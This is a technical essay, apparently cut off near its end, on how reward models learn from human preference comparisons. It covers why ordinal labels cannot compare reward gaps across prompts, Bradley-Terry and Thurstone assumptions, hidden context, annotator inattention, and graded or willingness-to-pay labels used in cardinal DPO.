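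Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Model A gives the better response to a medical question, model B gives the better response to a request for a poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers, Ann and Bob, agree about which response to each prompt is better. Ann values the medical improvement at 3 and the improvement in the poem at 1, so she prefers model A. Bob values them at 1 and 3, so he prefers model B.

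Ann and Bob would label every pair the same way. The algorithm therefore receives the same dataset from both and returns the same model, which is wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because Ann and Bob would agree on those too.

In Whitfill and Slocum's construction, the two developers agree even about gambles between responses to the same prompt, such as a mediocre answer for certain against an even chance of a good or a bad one. Choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. A dataset could therefore fix the proportions of all the gaps within each prompt, and the algorithm would still lack the information it needs about how gaps on one prompt compare in size with gaps on another.

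In their illustration, model A corrects a critical error in a medical recommendation on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, model A leads by 100 to 0.4, and model B would need 500 stylistic wins to draw level.

A companion result identifies exactly which features of a reward matter for choosing between models. Suppose the developer can rank all models consistently, without sudden jumps, and suppose that mixing two models with the same third model never reverses the preference between them. Whitfill and Slocum borrow a theorem about decisions under uncertainty, with prompts in the role of possible states of the world, to show that some reward function $r$ then represents the developer's preferences through the sum

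$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

A second reward function $r'$ represents the same preferences over models if and only if

$$r'(x,y) = a\, r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

For choosing a policy, the offset $b(x)$ can differ for every prompt, but the factor $a$, which sets the unit, has to be the same for all of them. Adding 50 to the reward of every response to the medical prompt adds 50 to both models' totals, so model A still wins. Dividing the medical rewards by 1,000 reduces the reward for the correction from 100 to 0.1, so model B wins by 0.4 to 0.1. Doubling the rewards on one prompt has the same effect on the sum as counting that prompt twice.

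The condition on mixtures excludes developers who care how answers to different prompts relate to each other. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to give the same view of a historical dispute in English and in French cannot express that wish as a sum over separate prompts.

### How far the theorem reaches

In the theorem, the developer's preference determines each label, so repeating a comparison adds no information. Real annotators sometimes change their answers and disagree with each other. If their labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with one noise scale $s$ for all prompts, then unlimited labels determine $u(x,y)/s + C(x)$, where $u$ is the true value and $C(x)$ is an offset for each prompt. The companion result permits exactly this form, with $1/s$ as the common factor. An algorithm could then find the best model from choices alone.

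The theorem therefore doesn't apply to noisy labels if the shape of the noise is known and its scale is the same for every prompt. The scale can remain unknown, because a common factor doesn't change which model is best. If the scale can vary from prompt to prompt, the theorem applies again. For example, a medical gap of 3 with a noise scale of 3 produces the same choice frequencies as a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1, so Ann and Bob could still supply identical data.

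Skalse and colleagues draw a similar distinction for tasks with many steps. Most of the data sources they study provide enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they only rank outcomes, and a ranking is not enough when chance affects which outcome occurs. Choosing one language model for many users involves the same kind of chance, since nobody knows which prompt will come next.

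The frequency of contrary choices can reveal the size of a reward gap in theory, but not in practice when the gap is large. A gap of 100 in units of noise would produce a contrary choice about once in $10^{43}$ judgements, so no feasible dataset could distinguish it from a gap of 50. Whitfill and Slocum apply their conclusion to RLHF and DPO as developers practise them. That goes beyond their theorem, and whether it holds depends on how people actually choose. They propose asking annotators directly how much each improvement is worth.

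The word "every" in the theorem also matters, because the order is enough to find the best model if one feasible model is at least as good as the others on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for evidence that prompts compete by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, and for some the loss rose steadily. They conclude that training makes trade-offs between prompts without any data on which trade-offs are worth making.

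That figure has other possible explanations. In a standard DPO run, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins with an implicit reward gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69. If a pair ends with a higher loss, its gap has become negative and the policy has moved towards the rejected response. If 27% of pairs end this way, the implicit reward ranks about 73% correctly, close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Mislabelled pairs and ordinary failures to generalise could account for much of the 27%. The result shows that training harmed some prompts and helped others, but not how often a better response to one prompt required a worse response to another.

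### Why a correct ranking can still train a policy slowly

Even without trade-offs, reinforcement learning depends on the size of reward gaps. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, change a response's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the policy's average. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by $g$. The better response is $g/2$ above the average, and the initial push toward it is its probability times that distance, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{g}{2} = g/4$. This is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01, even though the ranking is correct in both cases.

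Razin and colleagues generalise this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. If everything else in the bound stays the same, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 10 times larger. A low variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow, so training cannot easily speed up later.

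Accuracy doesn't prevent this. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. The model ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. They also construct a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but still trains the policy quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the rest.

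They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward and supplied the preference labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They put all the models on the same scale before measuring the variance, since multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$.

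| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly, so the negative figure doesn't show that accuracy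 is harmful in general.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With an inaccurate model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, as the policy found responses that the model overrated. Policies trained with accurate models also reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

Large gaps between scores can therefore speed up training even where they exaggerate the true differences. The fastest models in this experiment had a higher variance than the true reward. If a reward is too small everywhere, a developer can multiply it by a constant, but this does not help a prompt whose likely responses all have nearly the same score. Rescaling each prompt separately can help, but it changes the relative size of gaps between prompts.

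The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that clearly separates the typical responses of one language model may give almost equal scores to those of another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. Almost equal scores are not a problem for best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring response whether it leads by 0.001 or by 10.

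### Stopping and refusing

A developer who samples responses one at a time has to decide when to stop. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new response as a box that costs $c$ to open and contains a random reward $v$. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best rule, due to the economist Martin Weitzman, is to continue until the highest reward so far reaches the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

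$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau, 0)\big] = c.$$

At this threshold, the expected gain from one more response equals $c$, the amount deducted from the reward for generating it. Suppose half the responses to a prompt score 1, the other half score 0, and $c$ is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.8, so sampling continues until a response scores 1. Adding 5 to every reward raises the threshold to 5.8 and changes no decision. If the rewards are instead divided by 10, another response gains at most 0.05 on average, which is less than $c$, so sampling stops after the first response. Since $c$ is in units of reward, this kind of stopping needs comparable gaps but not comparable levels.

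Kalayci and colleagues stop sampling at a different score for each prompt. They reject a single cutoff, which would require comparable reward levels across prompts, because the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts, even with one reward model. While sampling, they estimate the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores and use it as that prompt's benchmark $\kappa$. A response with score $v$ receives an "acceptance rate" of $2\sigma(v-\kappa)$, capped at 1. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves this rate unchanged because $v$ and $\kappa$ shift by the same amount. With a target of 90%, sampling stops once the best score is within 0.2 of the benchmark. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, this method matched the quality of ordinary best-of-N sampling with 15% to 35% fewer responses at the stricter targets.

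The benchmark depends on what responses the language model can produce for a prompt, so it doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable. If every answer to a tax question is wrong, the rule still stops at one of the best wrong answers. Best-of-N has the same weakness, and Rho and Lee (2025) warn in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that it may return the least bad of many unacceptable responses. It would be better for a customer-service chatbot to pass such a question to a human, but the developer then needs to know the score above which responses are acceptable on each prompt. If that threshold is set to zero, only the sign of the score matters, so equal units are unnecessary. Setting the zero requires additional information, such as annotators' decisions to reject every response.

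### Selecting data across prompts

Reward models also help developers choose training data, and similar filters can need different information. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses two filters. The threshold filter keeps a pair of answers if one scores above a high threshold and the other below a low threshold. The gap filter keeps a pair if the difference between the scores exceeds a minimum. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and −1 and the minimum gap is 2. Both filters keep a pair with scores of 1.5 and −1.5. If the prompt's offset rises by 3, the scores become 4.5 and 1.5, so the threshold filter discards the pair but the gap filter still keeps it. However, the gap filter will discard more pairs from prompts on which people judge inconsistently.

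*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a filtering method that trains only on responses whose reward exceeds one threshold, the same for all prompts. It also describes reward-weighted regression, which trains on every response but multiplies each response's loss by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The same exponential appears in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels a prompt's offset, but reward-weighted regression has no such division. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an offset of 1 multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by 7.4. The relative weights of the responses within the prompt stay the same, so a model that could fit each prompt separately would learn the same policy. In a network that shares parameters across prompts, the offset changes how much that prompt influences training relative to the others.

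Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much levels matter for such selection. They pooled responses to many prompts, selected a fixed fraction by score, and checked the selected responses against separate quality ratings. They trained some reward models so that the average score for each prompt matched the average rating of its responses. At a fraction of 30%, these models selected higher-rated responses than models trained without the averages or with averages shuffled between prompts. This held for every random seed, on two sets of ratings and with two model sizes. In some experiments, the model that was most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set than the model trained on the correct averages.

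They also subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, from the scores given by six open reward models and two closed AI judges. This preserved the ranking within each prompt but made the selected responses less helpful. The averages must therefore have contained some useful information about quality. That information could come from features shared between prompts, or from the absolute ratings that some reward models are also trained on.

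However, a developer may not always want the highest-rated set, because selecting by reward level favours prompts that the language model already answers well and can leave few examples of harder prompts.

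## Whether consistency of choice can stand in for strength of preference

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards depends only on how consistently people choose between them. If 98% of annotators pick the first response, the gap is about 4, and if they split evenly, it is 0. A developer who uses these gaps to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. This assumption has a long history in psychology and economics, and it holds exactly under some conditions.

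### The case for the assumption

In 1927, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Someone who judges the same two samples many times doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that its impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. If two samples are close in quality, their curves overlap and the person often reverses the order. If they are far apart, the person hardly ever does. The distance between the typical values $S_1$ and $S_2$ is then

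$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the spreads of the two curves, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgement, and $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion of choices.

If all the spreads equal $s$ and the impressions are uncorrelated, the distance is $1.41\,s\,x_{12}$. A choice rate of 73% then means a distance of 0.87 spreads, and 90% means 1.81. Thurstone recommended this simplest version only for coarse measurement, because a 73% choice rate means twice the distance if the spreads are twice as large. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the method's proportions are only proportions of similar judgements, so it needs no correct answers and can apply to matters of taste.

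Economists later worked out what choice frequencies have to look like for such a scale to exist. Gerard Debreu gave one answer in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, describe it next to a similar result of their own. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a person chooses $a$ over $b$. The aim is to find a utility function $u$ such that, for any four options,

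$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d).$$

The inequality on the right is equivalent to $u(a)-u(c) \ge u(b)-u(d)$, so such utilities can exist only if $P(a,b) \ge P(c,d)$ always implies $P(a,c) \ge P(b,d)$. This requirement is called the quadruple condition. Debreu proved that it is also sufficient if the options are varied enough to produce every intermediate probability, without jumps. The utilities are then unique except for their zero and their unit.

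The proof doesn't require a logistic or normal curve. If a person chooses $a$ over $c$ exactly as often as $c$ over $b$, then $c$ lies halfway between $a$ and $b$, and finding further midpoints builds up a full scale. A prompt with two or three responses has too few options for this, so a reward model has to rely on an assumed curve to determine the spacing between them.

Consistency therefore recovers the exact relative sizes of gaps if choices depend only on differences in value, in the same way for every pair, and if the choice probabilities are known and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Repeated comparisons could test whether choices depend on value in this way within one prompt, but not across prompts. If $a$ and $b$ answer a medical question while $c$ and $d$ are limericks, the quadruple condition involves the probability of choosing a medical answer over a limerick, a choice annotators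 never face.

Even where a scale exists, treating its distances as a measure of how much people care requires a further assumption. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) distinguishes three rankings: which option is better, which preferences are more intense, and which choices are easier. Its "psychometric" utility represents all three with the same utility differences. That works only if the choices people care about most are also the ones they find easiest, a condition that can fail in several ways.

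### Choices that are nearly unanimous

Davidson and Marschak noticed the difficulty in their own definition. Practically everyone prefers six cents to five cents and $500 to nothing. Both choices have a probability of 1, so by the definition the extra cent is worth as much as the $500, which they call "intuitively absurd". They cite an old adage from the study of sensation that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless they are always or never noticed. Their theory therefore excludes any set of options in which someone would always choose one over another, and their experiments used wagers that avoided such choices.

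Developers of reward models can't easily do the same, because many responses are plainly worse than the ones they're compared with. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in each pair, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

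No choice is perfectly unanimous, but the last few contrary choices are likely to be slips, so even a large sample may not show fewer of them in the medical pair. If 1% of annotators click the wrong button regardless of the question, both pairs have a choice rate of 99% and a gap of 4.6. Extra labels would then only measure the misclick rate more precisely.

A typo produces such agreement because the two texts are otherwise the same, so nothing distracts from the difference. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a class of models that allow for this. The probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ depends on

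$$\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{d(a,b)},$$

where $d(a,b)$ measures how different the two options are and behaves like a distance. The more alike two options are, the more reliably people detect a given difference in value. With the logistic curve, some invented numbers give:

| Pair | True gap | Distance | Choice rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text with and without a typo | 0.1 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 |
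| Accurate and dangerous medical advice | 10 | 2.5 | 98% | 4 |
| Two different essays on one subject | 1 | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |

The better essay is ten times as big an improvement as the corrected typo, but the learned reward gap between the two essays is an eighth as large as the gap for the typo. This effect is likely when developers build pairs by making small edits to a response, because such pairs are unusually easy to compare.

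### Close votes and divided opinions

A 60/40 vote is ambiguous for another reason. Thurstone's law applies in the first place to one person who judges each pair many times. Thurstone was willing to extend it to a group in which each member judges once, provided the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a sample. The votes on their own don't reveal such a split. In each of these invented populations, 60% of people choose response A over response B:

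| Population | Average value of A minus B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers A, but wavers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% prefer A by 10 and 40% prefer B by 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 60% prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 10 | −3.4 | 0.4 |

Asking the same people again would identify the first population, because only its members would change their minds. Everyone in the second and third populations is perfectly consistent, so asking again would not tell those two apart.

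*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem as one of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include the annotator's identity or, if a developer merges helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, the instruction the annotator received. In the paper's example, a company's chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Some users see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and say whether they prefer it to other content. Most customers have high incomes and prefer the other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

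Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. The information is worth $-0.8 + 4 = 3.2$ on average, but the customers vote 80 to 20 against it, which gives it a gap of −1.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit rank the responses by their average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any score to any response. In elections, this ranking method is called the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

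We can compute the same average person by person, by replacing the value each person gives a response with its percentile among all the responses and then averaging the percentiles. A response that someone ranks first counts the same whether it is slightly better than their second choice or saves them from dropping out of college. Strong preferences therefore get too little weight if the aim is to maximise average value.

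One of their simulations shows how much this can matter. Options are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth $a$ to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth $2a$ to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still $a$. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option worth 0.9 on average level with one worth 0.4. Half the people put the first option below nearly everything else, and the other half's strong preference for it can't make up for that.

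Scores fitted to pooled comparisons still rank responses by their average value if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and if small differences in this noise can occur. This condition is close to Thurstone's condition of equal spreads. It guarantees only the order, since the spacing of the scores still depends on the shape of the noise. Outside such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context.

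They don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more. The people with the most extreme views about a chatbot's answers may be the ones a developer least wants to follow. But a developer has to know how strong preferences are in order to count their strength or deliberately limit its influence.

Distributional preference learning trains a model to give each response a distribution of values instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with its own centre and width, which amounts to Thurstone's law with unequal spreads and no correlation. The widths can reveal that labels conflict. On a dataset that combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the responses explained 53% of the variation in estimated value, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. This is a useful warning that a single score hides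 disagreement, but it doesn't show how much each side cares.

### Differences that people fail to notice

An even split can also occur when everyone would agree, if only they had looked closely enough. Xing models the log odds $\ell$ of choosing one response over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true gap, the difference in reward a person would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$, which can't be negative, again represents attention, and the default $\eta$ is a leaning unrelated to the true gap, for example towards tidier formatting.

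The formula comes from economic work on rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort of acquiring information. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$ to acquire, the best strategy multiplies the difference in payoff by $1/\kappa$ and adds a term for the person's overall tendency to choose each option. A high $\kappa$ therefore means low attention. The derivation gives the odds in a particular state of the world, but Xing adopts the simpler formula above as a working model of labels in general.

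Two summaries of a contract might differ only in rhythm, with a true gap of 0.2 and attention of 1. Two others might differ in a clause about liability, which few annotators check, with a true gap of 10 and attention of 0.02. Multiplying the gap by attention gives log odds of 0.2 for both pairs, so 55% of annotators choose the better summary in each. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both pairs a gap of 0.2, although the first difference is trivial and the second might ruin a client. Xing argues that developers should be especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions, where finding the important differences may take careful reasoning.

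Uneven attention explains the earlier example in which the Bradley-Terry fit put B above A, although A was better and won the vote. The true values were 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. Multiplying each difference in value by the attention for that pair gives log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0.

To find the fitted scores, set C's score to 0 and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. Suppose annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins match its actual wins, which gives two equations:

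$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A) = 0.599 + 0.599,$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B) = 0.401 + 0.881.$$

The right-hand sides already show the problem. A wins 59.9% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64.1%, because B beats C so often. By the Borda result, B must come first. Solving the equations gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B:

| Comparison | Observed choice rate | Rate predicted by the fit |
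|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

Every prediction is wrong by 13 percentage points, and one falls on the wrong side of 50%. More labels in the same proportions would only give more precise estimates of the same scores. Changing how often annotators compare each pair would help. If they compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score.

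Davidson and Marschak's theory rules out these choice rates. For three options, they show that a utility scale exists exactly when the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if people tend to choose A over B and B over C, they must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Here they would have to choose A over C at least 88% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time.

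Estimating attention along with reward wouldn't help, because labels alone can't separate the two. Xing's proof is short. Pick any set of true values and any attention levels, then set the default for each pair to

$$\eta = \ell - \beta\,\Delta^*.$$

Substituting this into the model gives the observed log odds, so the arbitrary values fit perfectly. For example, log odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 with attention of 1 and no default, a gap of 10 with attention of 0.1 and no default, or a gap of −2 with attention of 1 and a default of 3. In the third case, most people choose the worse response.

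A richer network has the same problem, since the competing explanations predict identical labels. A prior belief about attention could favour one of them, but the answer would then come from the prior. However, the proof allows attention and defaults to vary freely from pair to pair. If a developer had good reason to think that attention depended only on, say, response length, they could learn more from the data.

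Some defaults also cannot be detected as inconsistencies. Suppose annotators lean towards bulleted answers, which adds 1 to the log odds of a bulleted response against a plain one. If the plain response is better by 1 and attention is 0.5, its log odds are $0.5 \times 1 - 1 = -0.5$, and only 38% choose it. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such data exactly by adding 1 to the score of every bulleted response, so the choices satisfy strong transitivity even though the learned reward is wrong.

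### A task in which the true gaps are known

We can also use Xing's data on choices between two tilted bars to test these ideas, because the true gaps are known. The two bars' distances from the target angle differed by 0 to 3 steps.

The results partly support the traditional assumption. Over all participants, the log odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 with each step, or correct-choice rates of about 76%, 91% and 97% for one, two and three steps. Consistency increases with the size of the gap when the same people face differences of a single kind and many choices are available at each size, although a single choice gives almost no information about the gap.

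The slope also varied sixfold between participants, from 0.45 to 2.70. By these figures, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 79% of the time at the largest difference, and the most sensitive one 94% of the time at the smallest. If each had judged a separate set of pairs, the Bradley-Terry model would give the smallest difference a gap twice as large as the largest. Mixing their labels distorts the gaps less. With half the labels from each person, the learned gap for a difference of 3 steps is only 1.8 times the gap for 1 step.

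Participants also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. This is consistent with a default, though people may also look longer at an option they have begun to favour.

The main limitation is that the task tested perception. Nobody cares more about one pair of bars than another, so the experiment couldn't have produced a case like the typo and the dangerous advice. The sixfold range is also between people, and it reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention. For chatbot responses, attention would distort the gaps only if it varied between pairs or prompts. This seems likely when different annotators label different pairs and some errors are much harder to spot than others, but the experiment didn't measure it.

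### How the choice of pairs changes the gaps

In the three-response example, changing the mix of comparisons changed the ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue more generally that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses in the training data, because each score reflects an implicit comparison with those responses. The dependence disappears if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the data cover all the responses.

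The effect is easy to calculate for one common way of building preference data. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, has a judge pick the best as the chosen response, and uses either the worst or a random one of the others as the rejected response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which reward such data produce when the judge never makes a mistake.

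Their exact formula applies to a slightly different procedure, in which the rejected response is a fresh sample that had no part in the contest. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of generated responses to prompt $x$ that are no better than $y$. If no single response is very likely, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the prompt's offset. The ranking is correct for every N above 1, but the gaps grow in proportion to N − 1. Compare a response at the 90th percentile with one at the 45th, so that the ratio of their shares is 2:

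| N | Learned gap | Predicted preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 16 | 10.4 | 99.997% |

The responses, the judge and the true values are the same in every row. The gap is finite only because a fresh sample is sometimes better than the winner of the contest, and this happens less often as N rises. If the developer instead uses the worst of N separate samples as the rejected response, the gap at N = 4 is 7.2.

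In the usual procedures, where both responses come from the same N samples, the chosen response is always better, so the loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with such a limit, the fitted gaps approach those of the corresponding independent procedure as N grows.

Their experiments measured how accurately the reward models ranked responses but did not test the spacing of the scores. On one public set of prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, so a developer short of labels may well choose the larger N. But under the formula, raising N from 4 to 16 multiplies every gap between scores by five, which in reinforcement learning has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's $\beta$ by five.

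A developer can correct that uniform change with a new $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ can undo the distortion that the percentiles cause. At N = 4, the gap between responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles is 2.1. If a different language model wrote the candidates and the weaker response stood at the 80th percentile instead, the gap would fall to 0.35, though neither response had changed. The formula also gives the same gap of 2.1 between the 90th and 45th percentiles on every prompt, whether the candidates are limericks of nearly equal quality or medical answers that range from sound to lethal.

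## Collecting strength of preference from annotators

Consistency of choice is an unreliable guide to strength of preference, so a developer can try to record strength when annotators make each comparison. Annotators can state how strong their preference is, or the developer can infer it from how quickly they choose or how much they agree with each other.

| Method | Extra cost | What must hold for strengths to be comparable across prompts |
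|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | A choice from a longer list | The same words mean the same size of improvement on every prompt |
| Willingness to pay | 6% to 10% more time per item, by annotators' own estimate | Stated amounts are proportional to true value |
| Response time | Almost none, if the software logs it | People choose faster when they care more |
| Agreement between annotators | Several judgements of each pair | People agree more when they care more |

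All four methods concern the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so they can help make these differences comparable across prompts, but they can't reveal a prompt's offset.

### Graded labels

For Meta's Llama 2 models, annotators marked the response they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets store a similar judgement as a number from −3 to +3. The sign shows which response the annotator preferred, and absolute values of 1, 2 and 3 mean slightly better, better and much better.

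A single plain choice carries no information about the size of a gap, whereas a single graded label does. But the numbers suggest equal steps, and nothing in the words guarantees them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat each label as an interval on the scale of reward gaps, bounded by thresholds. Suppose an annotator's thresholds for Llama 2's four labels are 0.5, 1 and 4:

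| Label | Gap |
|---|---|
| Negligibly better | below 0.5 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better | 1 to 4 |
| Significantly better | above 4 |

Gaps of 1.1 and 3.9 then get the same label, while gaps of 3.9 and 4.1 get different ones. Developers have often assumed equal steps anyway. Llama 2's developers tried margins (numbers subtracted from the gap inside the training loss) of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four degrees, and HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the thresholds and the reward together from the data.

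Estimated thresholds can correct for unequal steps between categories, but the top category still has no upper limit. An annotator may choose "significantly better" both for a complete answer over an incomplete one and for a safe painkiller dose over a lethal one.

The thresholds may also differ between annotators, as the marks in the aesthetic-rating experiment did, or between prompts. An annotator may call one limerick "significantly better" than another by the standards of limericks, and apply a different standard to medical advice. The labels would then order the gaps within each kind of prompt but not across kinds. Guidelines that illustrate each degree with examples from several kinds of prompt might reduce this problem.

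### Willingness to pay

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to price each improvement, because amounts of money have equal steps and no top category. Annotators ranked the two responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the other. In a variant of the task, they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement, which counted as 1. The public dataset includes both versions.

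Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements on prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They earned about $15 an hour. Their untimed estimate was that pricing made each item take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the prompt is a question about common data structures. The better response explains several of them, and the other is only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses accurately explain the term "nuclear family", and one is slightly more formal and informative.

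People differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that scaling all amounts by a common factor doesn't change which model is best. But each training item had only one annotator, so scaling annotators differently also scales prompts differently.

The division works if all annotators receive similar items and have similar values. If one annotator mainly judged medical answers and another mainly judged poems, the division would make a typical improvement in a medical answer look as valuable as a typical improvement in a poem.

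To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the DPO loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the amount for a pair, the loss is

$$L = \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - w\right)^2.$$

They call this cardinal DPO. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the implicit reward gap grows, while the cardinal loss is lowest when the gap equals $w$. At the start of training, when every implicit gap is zero, ordinary DPO pushes all pairs apart equally hard, while the squared error in cardinal DPO pushes each pair apart in proportion to $w$. The data-structures pair is therefore pushed 49 times as hard as the nuclear-family pair.

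### Three training experiments

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the proportions in which the two models were mixed. In 401 trials, cardinal DPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which cardinal DPO was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16. Both counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.

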